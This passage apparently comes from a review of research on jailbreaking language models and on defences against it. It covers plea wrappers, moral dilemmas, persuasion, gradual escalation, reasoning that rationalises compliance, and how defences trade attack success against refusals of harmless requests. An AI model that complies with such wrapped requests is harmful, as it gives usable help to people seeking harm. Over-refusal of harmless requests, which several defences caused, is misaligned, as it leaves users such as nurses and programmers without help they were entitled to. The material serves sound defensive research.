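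The classifiers' scores combine precision and recall, so one with 90% precision and 80% recall scores about 85%. The 18 classifiers averaged 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning, and the best score on reasoning was 84%. In this test, 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers were harmful, but those shares don't describe ordinary models, because two of the four models that produced the replies were versions with their refusals deliberately suppressed. The totals also don't measure how often the reasoning and the answer in the same reply had different labels.

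### Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

A model's reasoning could show why it complied, or it could merely justify a decision the model would have made anyway. To test this, Yong and Bach had models regenerate any sentence that rationalised compliance until the rationalisation was gone. Everything before the sentence stayed the same, so any difference that followed was due to the sentence.

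The researchers measured two signals in the model's activations, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the request seemed. Across 102 cases, the rationalising sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm signal by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed them by −0.2 and 0.1. This is good evidence that the model's own words affect its later processing. It is weaker evidence that they affect its answers, because the comparison didn't measure how often the model refused. The researchers got more refusals when they artificially strengthened the harm signal after a rationalisation, but strengthening it might cause refusals whether or not the model had rationalised.

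Other results suggest that the reasoning is only part of the cause. In the model that Yong and Bach examined most closely, the activations already leaned strongly towards compliance at the end of the user's request, before the model had written anything, whereas before its reasoning training they had leaned towards refusal. After the researchers retrained the model to refuse, about 37% of its safe replies still contained a rationalisation, so a rationalisation doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. When Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers under pressure, its reasoning had often reached the right option first.

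Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models' robustness to harmful instructions in a user's message did not carry over to instructions inserted into their reasoning.

Outsiders often can't run tests like these on commercial models. Zhao and colleagues point out that many deployed systems don't reveal their raw reasoning, and that a summary is not equivalent to it. A summary could omit a rationalisation that mattered, or make the reasoning look more orderly than it was.

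## Which defences reduce the problem, and what do they cost?

A developer could stop every jailbreak by training a model to refuse every request. Researchers therefore judge a defence by how often attacks still succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and researchers test for it with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

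Most users would see a smaller increase in refusals than these tests show. Suppose 1% of the harmless requests to a chatbot resemble the test questions, and a defence raises its refusal rate on those from 2% to 27%. The chatbot then refuses an extra 0.25% of all harmless requests, or one in 400. But the extra refusals mostly affect the same groups of people, such as nurses who ask about overdoses and programmers who test their own software for weaknesses.

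### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing irrelevant cues as it would to the same prompt without them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions, one applied to the model's replies and the other to its activations.

The output version uses pairs of prompts. In the coin example, the clean prompt is "How does a magician make a coin vanish?" The model declines, saying that audiences enjoy magic because they don't know the secret. The wrapped prompt puts a plea in front of the same question: "It's my niece's birthday, and any library has books on this. How does a magician make a coin vanish?" This time the model explains the trick. The researchers save the model's reply to the clean prompt and train the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt.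 If *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are the tokens of the saved reply, training minimises

−[log P(*w*₁ | wrapped) + log P(*w*₂ | wrapped, *w*₁) + … + log P(*w*ₙ | wrapped, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)].

This sum falls as the saved refusal becomes more probable after the plea.

The model supplies the ideal replies, so nobody has to write them. Developers often reuse replies from an older training set, but those replies may follow an outdated policy or come from a weaker model. Irpan and colleagues argue that fresh replies avoid both problems.

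Each jailbreak pair consists of a harmful request from HarmBench and a wrapped version of it, which adds role-play, puts extra text before or after the request, or hides it in a long list of harmless requests. The dataset includes only pairs in which the model refused the original request and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs depending on the model.

The activation version leaves the reply alone and tries to make the model process the two prompts in the same way. Let h(*t*, *l*) be the activations at token *t* and layer *l* on the wrapped prompt, and h₀(*t*, *l*) the activations of the original, untrained model on the clean prompt. Training minimises the average, over tokens and layers, of the squared distance

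‖h(*t*, *l*) − h₀(*t*, *l*)‖².

For example, if the activations at one point are (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the wrapped one, the squared distance is (1 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. In the coin pair, the shared tokens are the question. If the plea came after the question, the prompts would share almost no tokens at the end, so the training could compare very few activations.

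Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They gave the small model Gemma 2 questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at a single layer raised this to only 65%, so the suggestion seems to affect the model through many layers.

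### Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers tested with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The first two columns of results show attack success rates, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless requests:

| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
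| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output consistency | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference for the clean reply over the wrapped one | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Imitation of an older model's replies | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The output version prevented most of the jailbreaks, but the model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The WildJailbreak column covers 105 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The model refused about 2 of them before training and about 28 afterwards.

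The extra refusals suggest that the model partly learned to treat the wrapping as a sign of harm, because a model that had only learned to ignore it would have kept answering these requests. This would make sense, since every jailbreak pair in its training ended in a refusal. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal in this experiment. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests that look harmful would address it. Some milder training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

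In the last row of the table, the model learned to imitate replies from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rather than its own replies to the clean prompt. Attack success still fell sharply, and the model answered more of the WildJailbreak requests than it did after output consistency training. This complicates the case for consistency, because much of the protection may come from practice at refusing wrapped requests, whichever model wrote the refusals.

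The source of the replies mattered more in the sycophancy experiments, where the old replies came from the much weaker GPT-3.5. Imitating them cut Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 90.3% to 66.4%. With output consistency training, accuracy was 89.1%. The share of questions on which Gemini avoided a suggested wrong answer rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, that share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%.

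The activation version did less to stop jailbreaks but usually had smaller side effects. The fall on XSTest is hard to interpret because that test has only 86 questions. All the over-refusal figures depend on a judge model. In a check on difficult cases, the researchers agreed with 79% of its verdicts on over-refusal, compared with 91% of its verdicts on harmful answers.

### Where there is no clean prompt

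Consistency training teaches a model to treat altered versions of a prompt as it treats the clean one, so it would make the model consistently unsafe if the clean answer was harmful. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by filtering out bad training pairs, but filtering can't supply good examples to replace them. In the experiments by Meincke and colleagues, models answered a plain question about a regulated substance 47% of the time. For requests like that, the developer would first have to teach the model to refuse the plain version.

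Someone also has to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. The niece's birthday shouldn't affect whether the model explains a coin trick, but a medical emergency is a good reason to miss a coffee appointment. If training treats too much of a prompt as irrelevant, the model might ignore facts that should change its answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say their tests for it were not exhaustive.

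The experiments didn't cover long conversations, which present a different problem. Suppose a user of the crossword chatbot has obtained six letters of a seven-letter answer and writes, "And the next one?" The question is meaningless without the earlier messages. A developer could use "What is 7 across?" as the clean prompt, but only after working out what the user is seeking across the whole conversation, which is often the hard part of detecting gradual escalation. In self-persuasion, the pressure also comes partly from the model's own replies, so a developer can't remove all of it by removing what the user added.

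### Discussing a dilemma without giving usable help

Moral dilemmas are a problem for any defence that relies on refusal, because students, doctors and many others have good reasons to discuss them. Chua and colleagues propose training a model to respond normally when doing what the user asks would be harmless, and otherwise to explain the ethical question without giving practical help. In the story about the children's hospital, the model could discuss whether a duty of secrecy should yield to the children's disappointment, but it wouldn't describe the trick.

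The defence has two parts. The first is a harm detector, a small neural network that reads the activations at layer 12 of a model with 32 layers and returns a number *g* between 0 and 1. The second is an adapter, a set of extra weights in the last 16 layers, where the researchers had seen the model's tendency to refuse weaken. If *x* is the input to part of a layer and W₀ its original weights, the new output is

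W₀*x* + (*g* + ε) × adapter(*x*),

where ε is an optional minimum strength. Suppose the original weights would produce the number 2 and the adapter would add −1.5. With ε at 0 and *g* at 0.9, the output is 2 − 1.35 = 0.65. With *g* at 0, it is still 2, as if the adapter weren't there.

Chua and colleagues first trained the detector, with a penalty for high values of *g* on harmless prompts. They then held the detector fixed and trained the adapter to produce the right kind of response. If they had trained the two together, the detector could have learned to return a low number for every prompt, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged.

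They tested the defence on small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, using 100 harmful requests. The table also includes a variant trained on full conversations:

| Model and defence | Dilemmas that succeeded | Refused on XSTest | Refused on FalseReject | MMLU score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 66% | 7% | 42% | 61% | 84.8% |
| Llama, defended | 1% | 14% | 60% | 56% | 86.2% |
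| Llama, defended, full conversations | 0% | 4% | 19% | 51% | 82.4% |
| Mistral, none | 44% | 1% | 11% | 49% | 66.0% |
| Mistral, defended | 1% | 6% | 14% | 56% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, defended, full conversations | 0% | 10% | 22% | 48% | 52.6% |

XSTest and FalseReject consist of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Compared with no defence, training on full conversations made Llama less likely to refuse these requests but Mistral more likely to. The training also reduced the success rate of logical appeals from 20% to 0% on Llama and from 41% to 0% on Mistral, so its effect was not limited to dilemmas.

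Chua and colleagues emphasise that the model is mathematically unchanged when *g* and ε are both 0, but the test scores suggest that this condition is often not met. Llama's knowledge score fell by up to 10 points and Mistral's coding score by almost 14, although the knowledge and coding questions are harmless. Either the detector reacted to some of those questions or the adapter kept a minimum strength above 0.

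Detectors in layers 20–24 were much better at recognising unfamiliar attacks than those in early layers, but a detector placed there would run too late to control the adapter's first few layers. The right layers also vary between models, so a developer would have to repeat the internal analysis for each model. A user could also ask for a series of explanations that are each harmless but together give practical help, and the experiments didn't test this.

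### Learning from lost arguments

Another defence is to train a model to reject arguments that have misled it. Huang and colleagues collected 9,497 cases in which one of their six models answered a yes-or-no question correctly and then abandoned that answer. They trained each model on 400 of its own failures, paired with replies that identified the persuasive tactic and kept the correct answer. They also tried an alternative that requires no further training, a system prompt telling the model to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments.

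| Model | Robustness with no defence | With the instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6%, but the instruction alone had already brought it to 95.0%. For both Llama models, the instruction worked much better than the training. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a method that adjusts relatively few parameters. This may explain some of the differences, but it can't explain all of them, because Mistral improved a great deal with the same method that failed on Llama.

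All the persuasion in this experiment favoured wrong answers, so the training may also have taught the models to reject corrections. Tan and colleagues show how serious this problem can be. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, in two ways on the questions in their DuET-PD test. One version rewarded the model only for resisting false claims. The other also rewarded it for accepting corrections. These are the results on new questions after three persuasive messages:

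| Training | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| An instruction to be cautious | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Resistance only | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Resistance and openness | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Resistance training made the model hardly ever change its answer, whether or not the user was right. Balanced training worked far better on safety questions than on knowledge questions. The rate of accepting corrections exceeded the rate of giving up right answers by 56 percentage points on safety questions and 16 on knowledge questions. Accuracy after misleading persuasion rose from 4.21% to 76.54% on safety, but only from 1.25% to 9.93% on knowledge.

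The contrast may be due to a shortcut. In the safety questions, one option is safe and the others are harmful, so a model can learn to accept any message that favours the safe option and reject any other, without evaluating the arguments. The right answer to a chemistry question has no such distinguishing feature. The model's accuracy on the safety questions before any persuasion also rose, from 72% to 89%, which suggests that it had become better at recognising safe options. The shortcut might be enough to prevent jailbreaks if the model recognised harm as well in open-ended requests as in multiple-choice questions.

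### Why confidence didn't help

In one defence, software calculates how confident the model was in each reply and adds the score to the conversation, so that the model can keep its firm answers and reconsider its doubtful ones. In *Firm or Fickle?*, this helped ordinary chat models keep their correct answers. Li and colleagues later tried it on reasoning models and found no benefit. Average accuracy during the challenges was 98.5% without the scores and 98.3% with them. Random scores between 0.5 and 1 did slightly better than real ones, at 98.9%. With so little room for improvement, these differences don't show much, but they give no reason to use the method.

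Confidence scores averaged 96.1% and never fell below 78%, but they barely predicted whether an answer was correct (the correlation was −0.08, which isn't statistically significant). Li and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes a model overconfident because the arguments it generates for an answer raise its confidence in that answer.

The way they calculated confidence may have inflated these figures. They used the probabilities of five tokens, those in "The correct answer:" and the letter of the chosen option, and took the geometric mean:

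confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅)^(1/5).

The first four tokens are a fixed phrase that the model was told to write, so their probabilities should be close to 1. If the model gave its chosen letter a probability of only 0.5, its confidence score would still be 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. This could explain why the scores were so high, but not why they were so uninformative, because taking a fifth root doesn't change their order. When Li and colleagues used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones, they got 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

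Asking a model to state its confidence can make it less robust to persuasion. Huang and colleagues asked the six models to rate their certainty from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. On the hate speech questions, the smaller Qwen model's robustness to the basic appeals fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. Robustness sometimes rose, as it did for Mistral on medical questions, from 4.7% to 28.1%. The researchers suggest that stating a number may expose doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or that the extra task may interfere with answering.

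A model's stated confidence may still be useful as a warning. It tended to decline over several messages before the model changed its answer, so software that tracked it might detect that a change was coming. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping such monitoring separate from the model's replies.

### Checking a request against written rules

Developers can also train a model to compare each request with a list of rules before it answers. Yang, Shi and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025). The trained model first summarises what the user wants. It then checks whether the request falls into any of eight categories of harm, such as privacy violations or misinformation, and gives a reason. Finally, it answers or refuses.

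If the model had a rule against revealing magicians' secrets, it would summarise the birthday plea as a request for the method behind a coin trick. The summary would leave out the niece and the library, and would be close to the clean prompt in consistency training. Here, though, the model has to find the clean version itself, so this defence could in principle also work on a long conversation.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 4,994 short harmful requests in slang, in unusual dialects or with persuasion such as role-play and expert endorsements. They added harmless requests with the same kind of check before the answer, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse after every check. They report attack success rates close to zero across 26 types of attack. Some of the persuasive test prompts came from the same benchmark that supplied examples for the training rewrites, so those results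 may overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar persuasion. The trained models also resisted attacks that forbid the usual refusal words, which is better evidence that the method generalises.

A model that writes out a safety check can still give an unsafe reply. Mao and colleagues found that reasoning models often identify a risk and then override their own warning. In tests by Chua and colleagues, telling a model to reason step by step raised the success rate of dilemma-based jailbreaks from 66% to 73% on Llama and lowered it from 44% to 36% on Mistral. Training has to teach models to refuse the requests they have classified as harmful.

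That link can become too strong. Chua and colleagues also tested RATIONAL, a related method that trains a model to write a safety rationale before its final response. It cut the success rate of dilemmas to 3% on Llama and 5% on Mistral, but both models then refused 88% of the harmless FalseReject requests, up from 42% for Llama and 11% for Mistral. Llama's MMLU score fell from 61% to 41%. Other models trained to check rules may refuse less, since the choice of harmless training examples matters. Yang and colleagues took theirs from a general collection of tasks such as summarising and brainstorming, which probably includes few requests that look dangerous.

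### A judge outside the conversation

An external classifier has given no earlier answers that a user could call hypocritical, and the user can't bargain with it in the chat. But the text it classifies can still mislead it. If it treats the story about the hospital as true, it may reach the same wrong conclusion as the model.

Chua and colleagues tested one such classifier, LlamaGuard 3, against their dilemmas on a sample of 50 requests. They also tried reminding the model to behave responsibly and using SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the characters in a prompt.

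| Target model | No defence | LlamaGuard 3 | Reminder | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 36% | 12% | 32% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 16% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 36% | 24% | 52% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 72% | 20% | 56% | 68% |

LlamaGuard was the most effective of the three on every model except GPT-4o, where the reminder worked better. SmoothLLM did little because changing a few letters can stop an optimised string from working but doesn't change what a dilemma means. LlamaGuard was less effective against another multi-turn attack, which approaches a harmful subject through related topics. On Llama, it reduced that attack's success rate only from 36% to 28%.

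Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that this kind of weakness arises because many classifiers look for categories of harmful content, and the early messages in a gradual attack contain none. By the time the harm is explicit, the model may already be answering. They propose also looking for manipulation techniques. They tested GPT-5 as a detector on their collection of student conversations, with and without a description of those techniques in its prompt.

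Classifiers also block some harmless conversations, and because harmless conversations are so common, even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and a classifier catches 95% of attempts but also blocks 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will block 95 attempts and 999 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten blocked conversations will be harmless. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback of this kind in the classifier it added before restoring Fable 5.

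Combining a classifier with a trained model should help if they make different mistakes. If the model complies with 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 30% of harmful replies, 3% of attacks succeed when the errors are independent. Up to 10% could succeed if the same stories get past both.

### How the defences compare

The defences try to keep different things constant, and most of the evidence for each comes from a different set of models and attacks:

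| Defence | What it tries to make consistent | Evidence | Over-refusal and other costs | Main untested case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output consistency training | Replies to the plain and wrapped forms of a request | ClearHarm attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 68% to 3% | Answers to harmless WildJailbreak requests fell from 98% to 73% | Long conversations |
| Activation consistency training | Internal processing of the two forms | ClearHarm attacks fell from 68% to 52% | WildJailbreak answers fell from 98% to 95% | Long conversations |
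| Explain or engage | Refusal of practical help, whatever the moral framing | Dilemmas on Llama fell from 66% to 1% | Mixed effects on over-refusal; some lower knowledge and coding scores | Harmless explanations that add up to help |
| Training on persuasion failures | Correct answers before and after an argument | Large gains for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, almost none for Llama | Over-refusal not measured; may make a model reject corrections | Harmful requests |
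| Training for resistance and openness | Correct answers, while allowing corrections | Safe answers abandoned fell from 94% to 14% | Over-refusal not measured; the model still gave up 74% of correct knowledge answers | Open-ended harmful requests |
| Confidence scores | Later answers with earlier certainty | No benefit for reasoning models | Over-refusal not measured; stating confidence often lowered resistance | Refusals |
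| Reasoning about safety rules | The verdict on a request and the response to it | Near-zero success reported for 26 types of attack | Can be severe, as with RATIONAL | Gradual escalation |
| External classifier | The final decision, whatever the model has agreed to | Dilemmas on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 76% to 16% | False alarms on harmless conversations | Attackers who adapt to the classifier |

The figures are not enough to rank the defences, because a method that stops nearly all the dilemmas in one study might do badly on the wrapped prompts in another. A fair comparison would apply every defence to the same model, measure both attack success and over-refusal, and include harmless requests in the same persuasive wrapping as the harmful ones. Without those harmless requests, a model could score well by refusing every prompt that uses the wrapping.

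A result near zero also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Chua and colleagues used one attacking model and did not search thoroughly for better prompts, so they regard their success rates as a probable lower bound. The rates they measured with their defence in place are probably lower bounds too, and an attacker who knew how the defence worked might design dilemmas that the detector would miss.
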